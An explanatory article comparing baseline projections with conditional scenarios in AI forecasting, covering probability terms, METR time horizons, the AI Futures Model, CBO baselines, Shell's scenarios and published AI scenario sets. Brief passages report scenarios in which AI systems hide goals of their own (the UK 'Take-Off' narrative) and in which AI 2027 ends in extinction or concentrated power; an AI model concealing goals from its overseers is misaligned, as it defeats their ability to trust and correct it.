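# Baseline projections and conditional scenarios in forecasting the future of AI

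## What a baseline projection and a conditional scenario each claim

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main forms. A baseline projection gives the most likely or central course of events, usually with a range of uncertainty. A conditional scenario describes what would follow from an assumption, which may itself be unlikely. Economists, climate researchers and company planners have used both, and debated which is more useful, for decades.

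Two publications from 2026 on AI and the US economy show the difference. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in each group expected growth of about 2.5% a year around 2030. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built three scenarios in which gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, and they assigned no probabilities to them. Readers can use the survey's growth figure in a plan because it reflects what informed people expect. The scenarios don't provide such a figure, but they describe what would have to be true of AI for the economy to be nearly a third larger than it would be without AI, and what would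 then happen to wages and jobs, which readers can't work out from a median of 2.5%.

### The probability terms

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster thinks about US growth in 2030, rounds to a handful of values, and writes down this one:

| Growth in 2030 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 15% |
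| 2% | 30% | 45% |
| 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 4% | 15% | 85% |
| 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 15% | 5% | 100% |

The probabilities are invented, but the economy's growth rate reaches 15% by 2030 in the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

The mode is the single most likely value, here 2%. The median is the value with half the probability on each side. In a short list like this, it is the value at which the running total of probabilities passes 50%, which is 3%. The mean is the sum of each growth rate multiplied by its probability, which is 3.35%. A forecaster with one set of beliefs could therefore honestly give any of these three numbers when asked "what do you expect?" Only the mean changes when an extreme value becomes more extreme. If the last row read 30% growth instead of 15%, the mean would rise to 4.1%, while the mode and median would stay the same.

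The median is the 50th percentile. The 10th percentile is the value with a tenth of the probability at or below it (1% in the table), and the 90th is the value with nine-tenths at or below it (5%). Forecasters often state the uncertainty around a baseline as the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which holds 80% of the probability in a smooth distribution. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' pooled range for growth in 2030 was 0.73% to 4.56%.

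A tail event is an outcome far from the centre of the distribution, with a low probability and often large consequences. In the table, the tail event is growth of 15%, which has a probability of 5%. It lies outside the 10th-to-90th percentile range, so someone who saw only "3%, with a range of 1% to 5%" could not tell whether the forecaster had in mind an unprecedented boom, a collapse, or nothing in particular.

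Conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another holds: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose the forecaster puts a 20% chance on rapid AI progress, and a 15% chance on rapid progress *together with* growth of 4% or more. Then the probability of growth that high, given rapid progress, is 15/20, or 75%. Without the condition it is only 30%, the sum of the last three rows of the table. The probability of rapid progress, given growth of 4% or more, is 15/30, or 50%. The 75% could be a good estimate whether rapid progress had a 20% chance or a 2% chance, because a conditional forecast does not indicate how likely its condition is. That probability needs a separate estimate.

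A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to establish the term, defined it as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario writing. A scenario adds detail to a bare condition such as "AI progress is rapid" by specifying which tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, and how governments respond. Each added detail makes the scenario less probable. For example, if rapid progress has a 20% chance, and fast adoption has a 50% chance given rapid progress, the chance of both is 10%.

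### Three kinds of "scenario" and two kinds of "baseline"

People use "scenario" to mean three different things. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts them by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the plain-language companion to the three scenarios, says of the middle one that AI is capable of doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. Someone who wrote this as a most-likely story would be making a prediction in narrative form, and would be wrong if AI could not do that by 2030. Korinek and colleagues mean it as an exploratory what-if. They claim only that certain consequences, such as an 8.3% gain in GDP, would follow if the condition were met, so if AI falls short, their claim remains untested. A government might also adopt the statement as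 a goal and write a recommended path towards it, which Aalto University describes as working backward from a desired end state within the bounds of the possible. A critic of that path would argue that the steps do not lead to the goal, or that the goal is a bad one. Objecting that the path is unlikely is weaker, since the point of recommending it is to make it more likely.

Börjeson and colleagues count predictive work as a kind of scenario because so many practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have called it one. The word "scenario" on its own is best kept for the exploratory what-if, which is the sense that contrasts with a baseline projection.

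In practice, people mix up predictions, what-ifs and choices. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, as telling Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize", which treats the scenarios partly as choices. Readers tend to treat them as predictions. Anthropic notes that some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Both complaints are about likelihood, which Anthropic had declined to address.

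"Baseline" is also ambiguous, and this is easier to miss because both kinds of baseline look like a single line on a chart. One kind is an all-things-considered forecast. Karger and colleagues asked for this kind, which they also call unconditional. Each respondent was to allow for AI and for every other trend or shock, including new laws, wars and recessions, weighted by how likely it seemed.

The other is a projection under standing assumptions. The best-known American example comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress. CBO (2026) projects the budget and the economy over ten years if tax and spending laws "generally remained unchanged". The budget figures reflect laws in place on January 14, 2026, and leave out appropriation acts that the House and Senate passed after that date. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026),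 growth is 2.2% in 2026 and then averages 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. These growth figures include an effect from AI, because CBO expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points.

Strictly, CBO's baseline is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that current law stays in place. Congress often changes the law. Between CBO's projections of January 2025 and February 2026, a single tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, and higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. CBO holds the law fixed so that legislators can measure a proposed law against the baseline, which they couldn't do if the forecast already guessed at that law. CBO's 1.8% and the survey's 2.5% are therefore answers to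 different questions, and they cover different years. Different views about AI probably explain some of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free world

A baseline can also rest on the assumption that nothing very strange happens. Kahn and Wiener (1967), in *Toward the Year 2000*, called such a projection "surprise-free", meaning that it would be less surprising than any other specific possibility. They began with thirteen long-running trends that they expected to continue, including urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They grouped the events of the century so far into blocks of thirty-three years to see what had changed from one block to the next. Then they projected population, output and other measurable quantities forward.

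Their surprise-free projections took in whatever theory and evidence shaped expectations at the time, so they could differ from naive extrapolations. For world population in 2000, naive extrapolation gave 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The true number was about 6.1 billion. They also gave ranges for some figures, such as American output, which had been $692 billion in 1965. They thought it might be anywhere from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion by 2000, in 1965 dollars.

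Kahn and Wiener combined the most likely predictions into a "Standard World" and described eight "canonical variations" on it: two with closer cooperation between nations, three in which countries turned inward, and three with more disorder. All eight stayed within or close to the surprise-free projection, and even the disorderly ones contained no large central war. Kahn and Wiener also listed what they were ruling out, including invasion, revolution, famine, depression, new mass movements, and a China growing at 10% a year. China later grew at close to that rate for three decades. The Standard World also included a Soviet Union of 350 million people in 2000, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

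Kahn and Wiener wrote that thirty-three years without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising. A surprise-free future can nevertheless be the most likely single outcome. Suppose twenty independent kinds of upheaval are possible over the period, each with a 10% chance. Each one probably won't happen, so the most likely combination is that none of them does. The probability of that combination is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which leaves about an 88% chance of at least one upheaval. Kahn and Wiener also admitted that over long periods the curve of probabilities often looks nearly flat, so the choice of a central story is almost arbitrary.

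### Shell, and two complaints

Pierre Wack was working for Shell's French company when he came across Kahn's approach and wondered whether a business could use it. From 1971 to 1981 he ran the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment. Wack (1985) tells this story in *Scenarios*. He is describing his own work, which should limit how much anyone concludes from it.

In 1965 Shell had adopted a six-year planning system that, in Wack's view, assumed "more of the same". In his first experiment, in France, he built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the state's oil policy (liberalised or unchanged). Managers could not act on them. They found a company-wide set of four no more useful. That set included a surprise-free scenario taken almost whole from the old planning system. Wack thought such a scenario rarely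 came true but should be included, because managers would reject the whole set if none of the scenarios matched their own outlook. He came to dismiss scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, as "first-generation" work.

The 1972 scenarios fell into two families. In one, the oil supply was interrupted around 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, the world had enough oil, and Wack's team used this family to show managers what their existing plans depended on. The team included one scenario in the second family, known as "three miracles", because it was improbable. It required three extremely unlikely things to happen together. The first was finding the necessary reserves in every oil province, though Shell's own staff put the chance of doing so in any one province at 30%. With only four provinces and independent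 odds, the probability of success in all of them would be below 1%.

Much of what made Shell's famous scenarios impressive was a good forecast. By Wack's own account, he presented the disruption family of scenarios as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team regarded a sharp rise in oil prices as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt. The oil shock came that autumn, earlier than they had expected. This account fits badly with the claim in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. The scenarios also had less effect on the company than their reputation suggests. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

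Wack objects that forecasts are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but fail "when they are needed most". Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which it mostly does. In the summer of 1981, the median projection from five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. A forecaster could reply that a proper distribution, unlike a single number, would have left room for a recession, but Wack also cites a range that failed. In 1978 a well-regarded oil company published a range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

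Forecasters complain that no outcome can count against a scenario. As Abdelwahed and colleagues summarise the usual convention, a scenario is plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely, and no scenario in a set ranks above another. A planner who offers a boom, a slump and something in between, with no probabilities, can't be shown to be wrong. Fred Charles Iklé, writing alongside Kahn and Wiener in *Toward the Year 2000*, argued that without some way of gauging the quality of predictions, all work on the future would remain "essentially dilettante". He meant every sort of prediction, but the criticism applies most strongly to scenarios. Iklé did not think that checking predictions against events was enough, either, since many trivial and useless ones come true. He distinguished "guiding predictions", which help people choose by telling them what would follow from each of their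 options. Those are conditional forecasts, and most of them can't be checked against events because most of the options are never taken.

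## How a baseline for AI is built and given an uncertainty range

To build a baseline, a forecaster picks something measurable, fits a trend or model to its past values, states what the projection holds fixed, and extends the result to a date or threshold. The forecaster then adds an uncertainty range. In AI, the earlier choices can matter more than the range, because people who accept the same data still disagree about which years to base the trend on and what level it must reach.

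### Choosing a measurement

Many AI forecasts start from the "time horizon", a measure that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

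METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do them against the clock, and estimates the time where it has no successful human attempt. Each model tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 1.2 hours when h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, were close to these, so the model's time horizon can fairly be described as "12 hours" at a 50% success rate or "a little over an hour" at 80%.

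The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in a March review of its own method (METR, 2026) it still named the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

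Some of these errors do limited damage to a forecast because they shift the forecast date by the same amount however distant it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times and found that a systematic error in them could change every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, meaning how long horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, the forecast date shifts by about eight months. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further ahead it is.

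A bigger worry is that benchmark tasks are the wrong thing to measure. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which isn't true of most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean the benchmark trend is too steep as well as too high.

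METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

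Other forecasters begin with inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power ("compute") used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Compute depends on chip prices and investment, so it is easier to project than ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, counts compute among the inputs with real predictive value. The forecaster must still estimate how much each increase in compute improves ability. One way is to use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, put the leading score at 161 in the summer of 2026, rising by 15 points a year, and assume that every tenfold increase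 in training compute adds the same number of points.

### Fitting and extending the trend

METR fits an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time, to models' time horizons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, this matched the data much better than a straight line, or than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because horizons have shown no sign of levelling off, and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. These are sensible reasons to leave a ceiling out of the projection, but they are weak evidence that none exists.

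The choice of units may also hide changes in the pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 26 AI systems and 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose with length among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily among shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

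The choice of which years to fit matters even more. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged task set, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. Suppose the threshold of interest is 768 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work and six doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives August 2029, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives a date near the end of 2027. The analysis predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The fitted line doesn't show whether this will happen, so a forecaster has to judge it separately.

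Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the true trend, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

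The choice of threshold is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for this from three years to one. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. Epoch AI notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, because one considers benchmarks a poorer guide to it.

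Finally, a projection needs a statement of what it holds fixed. Extending METR's line assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, including growth in compute and research staff. The AI Futures Project was unclear for some time about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters assumed they did not. Since August 2026 its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. It still uses the phrase "all-things-considered", but the forecasts now depend on that assumption, just as CBO's budget projections depend on current law. Someone who expects regulation or a voluntary pause would therefore expect later dates.

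### Ranges from past errors and from simulation

One way to get a range is to measure how wrong earlier forecasts were. For a forecast two years ahead, the forecaster collects old two-year forecasts, subtracts each from what happened, and draws a band wide enough to contain, say, 80% of those errors. The band reflects every cause of error that operated in the past, including ones nobody has identified, but it leaves out anything the past sample did not contain. The method also needs many old forecasts of the same kind. A budget office has decades of them, but Sarma and colleagues point out that few AI forecasts can yet be checked against what happened.

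Past revisions are a poor but available substitute for measured forecast errors. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, Eli Lifland lists his own and Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved about 40 years, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020. Lifland's moved 29 years, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. At least one median in each pair must therefore be wrong by 14 years or more. A range based on revisions of that size would be decades wide, but later revisions have been much smaller, so these are a weaker guide to how wide a range should be now.

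Simulation uses a model in place of the missing record. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value for each input, runs the model, notes the arrival date and repeats. The spread of dates is the uncertainty range. The AI Futures Model, for example, first simulates AI taking over coding, then AI matching human "research taste" (skill in choosing which experiments to run), and then the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI development. The model originally used METR's time horizons to determine when coding would be automated. The August 2026 version can also use how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue, and each forecaster chooses how to weight the three.

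A simulation accounts for uncertainty about the model's inputs but not for the chance that the model itself is wrong. Its users can correct for this only by adjusting the results using their own judgment. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, so he lowered it to 60%.

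Less than three months later, the model's range failed a test. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive forecast they had made with the model had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

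Events with a 4% chance do happen, and the speed-up estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model had been wrong and began looking for the cause. In the meantime, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. Among these, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. This kind of filtering fits the model's inputs to new evidence but doesn't change its structure, which Lifland and colleagues suspected was at fault.

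### Ranges from experts and from judgement

A forecaster can also ask experts for percentiles and pool them. Karger and colleagues pooled economists' answers to get their range for growth. The two common ways to pool can give very different ranges. Suppose one expert puts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for some event at 20, 30 and 40 months from now, while another puts them at 60, 80 and 100.

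Averaging the percentiles gives 40, 55 and 70 months. The range from 40 to 70 months is supposed to hold 80% of the probability, but the first expert gives it only 10% and the second about a quarter. If we assume that each expert's forecast is a bell curve, averaging the probabilities instead gives 23, 47 and 93 months. This wider range reflects the experts' disagreement, although its median falls where neither expert puts much probability. Averaging percentiles makes more sense when the experts hold roughly the same view and differ by small errors. When they have different theories of what will happen, it hides their disagreement, which is the main thing a reader should know.

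Neither method can account for something all the experts missed, or correct for how the question was worded. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though one might expect it to follow closely. Even with a single definition, changes in framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, and a range pooled from answers to one wording does not include that variation.

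The last source of a range is judgement, which central banks have often expressed as a fan chart, a central path with shaded bands that widen into the future. The Bank of England first published one for inflation in 1996 and has since abandoned them. The Bank first based the fan's width on past forecast errors, and its policymakers then widened, narrowed or tilted the fan according to the risks they saw.

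The tilt comes from a two-piece normal distribution, which is two halves of different bell curves joined at the mode. If m is the mode, σ₁ the spread below it and σ₂ the spread above it, the density at x is:

- A × exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ₁²) when x is below m
- A × exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ₂²) when x is above m

The constant A = 2 / (√(2π) × (σ₁ + σ₂)) makes the two halves meet and the total probability equal 100%. The probability of an outcome below the mode is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is m + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁). To draw the fan, the forecaster chooses m, σ₁ and σ₂ for each future date, calculates the percentiles, and connects each percentile from one date to the next.

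Suppose a growth forecast has a mode of 2%, with a spread of 1 point below and 2 points above. One third of the probability then lies below 2%. The median is 2.6%, the mean is 2.8%, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.0% to 4.9%. This shape can show more risk on one side, but only moderate risk. Because bell curves have thin tails, it gives growth of 15% or more a chance of less than one in ten billion. A policymaker who thinks such a boom has a 5% chance can't express that by tilting the fan. The chart also leaves out the reasons for the tilt, so two people worried about different things could draw the same fan.

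### The most likely date and the even-odds date

In the earlier example, the threshold is six doublings away. If the doubling time is uncertain, the forecaster can give it a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Here the median is 7 months, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are about 4.1 and 12 months. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(12/7) / 1.28, or about 0.42.

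The arrival time is six times the doubling time, so it is lognormal too, with the same σ and a median of 6 × 7 = 42 months. The mode of a lognormal is its median times exp(−σ²), and the mean is its median times exp(σ²/2). That gives:

| Summary of the forecast | Months from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 25 | 10% |
| Mode | 35 | 34% |
| Median | 42 | 50% |
| Mean | 46 | 58% |
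| 90th percentile | 72 | 90% |

Arrival is most likely around month 35, but the chance of arrival by then is only about one in three. The doubling time can't fall below zero but can be very long, so the probability rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly. Each later month is less likely than month 35, but there are so many of them that together they account for about two-thirds of the probability.

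The gap between the two dates grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If σ rises to 0.8 and the median stays at 42 months, the mode falls to 22 months and the mean rises to 58. Someone who followed only the forecaster's "most likely date" would think the forecast had moved more than a year closer, though only the forecaster's confidence had changed.

Running the model once with every input set to its median does not always give the median forecast. It does in the example, because only one input is uncertain. But if a milestone needs two independent things, each with the arrival time in the table, setting both to their medians gives 42 months. The chance that both have arrived by then is only a half times a half, or 25%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about month 53.

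### How press reports misread AI 2027

All three numbers figured in public confusion about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond the best humans, during 2027. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group tried to write down what it thought most likely on the main questions, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. Even the scenario's writers thought some details unlikely. Lifland gave the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

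The year 2027 was the mode of the forecast, meaning the single most likely year for AGI. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, and newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a "leading AI expert" had delayed his timeline. According to the group, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. All four newspapers took an output on the model's website to be Kokotajlo's, but it used Lifland's inputs.

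Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later, to January 2035. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates Kokotajlo's shift by a year and Lifland's by four. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

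In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which the two forecasters later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

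After METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters behind the November update thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would more likely than not exist by the end of 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast of April 2025 had made a weaker claim, that 2027 was the most likely single year, although the post's headline suggests a return to that forecast by placing the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". For AI that can do all white-collar work, which is roughly the group's definition of AGI, the forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% before 2028.

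Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects specifically to those last figures. The AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything as more of the same research. People who expect a longer wait usually think something outside the lab will slow this step, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR's report covered only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli is unsure whether they are right. If they are, the filtered simulations could be accurate about when superhuman AI researchers arrive but still predict the broader AI years too early.

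## How sets of AI scenarios are built

Forecasters disagree about whether superhuman AI researchers would soon lead to AI that can do every other job. Someone building a baseline has to put odds on each answer, while someone building a set of scenarios can leave the dispute open and write a separate account for each. Readers will only read a handful of accounts, so the scenario builder has to choose which disputes to treat this way. Builders of AI scenarios have mostly combined the main uncertainties, told a story forward from the present, or run one model under different settings.

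### Combining critical uncertainties

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for the world in 2030 that civil servants can use to test policies. It follows the method of an earlier set, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts.

In 2023 the office first picked five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and are very hard to predict. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, for a total of 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each one up as a narrative.

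The 2026 set uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best models, how secure AI systems are, how far people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how well nations cooperate. The 2023 set treated displacement as part of adoption. The office separated the two after peer review, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, and the ends are relative. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026.

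Two of the narratives, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, organisations limit what AI may do on its own, few jobs disappear, and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, which spreads the economic benefits but also lets attackers get ahead of defenders. Comparing the two shows a civil servant that AI can be disruptive even when progress is slow.

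In two other narratives, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Humans still oversee most tasks in Augmented Growth, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, firms remove people from the process, large numbers of office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. In the last narrative, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and some systems hide goals of their own.

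The Government Office for Science left UK government action out of all five scenarios so that a department can add its own policy and ask what would change. It also ruled estimates of likelihood out of scope, though its findings include some. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and nations compete at the frontier.

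This method depends on the builders' ideas about which outcomes go together. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely adopted. It acknowledged that cost, law or public distrust could keep adoption of very capable AI low, but none of the five narratives describes this outcome.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a variant of the method. Its team listed 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. It tried to choose factors that did not simply follow from one another, so it left out job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The nine factors give 512 combinations, which the team cut down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out a single pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations. CFG acknowledges that one pairing it dropped,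 powerful open models without large-scale misuse, was plausible. The team left it out because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It sorts the scenarios by whether AI advances quickly or gradually and whether one developer or many lead the field. Those two questions allow only four combinations of answers, so at least two scenarios must have the same combination.

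### Stepping forward from the present

Combining uncertainties produces a picture of the world at a fixed date, and the scenario builders then have to invent the events that lead to it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead worked forward from the present. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and comments from more than 100 people.

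Each period starts from the situation at the end of the one before. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them much, while coding agents begin to change how programmers work. In late 2025, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and is building the largest data centres in the world. Its Agent-1 model takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did. In later periods, AI that is good at coding speeds up the research that produces better AI.

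Working this way forces the writers to ask who would do what next and how long it would take, which a grid of uncertainties does not. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They wrote the "race" ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome, and then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises. That branch is hopeful only by comparison, since Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the outcome of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

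*AI 2027* was written to predict, so it is closer to a forecast in story form than the British narratives are. At each step, the writers kept one continuation and dropped the others. The two endings share everything before they split, so a reader who expects AI research to remain mostly human work for another decade learns little from either. Branching earlier would help, but two options at each of ten periods would produce 1,024 stories.

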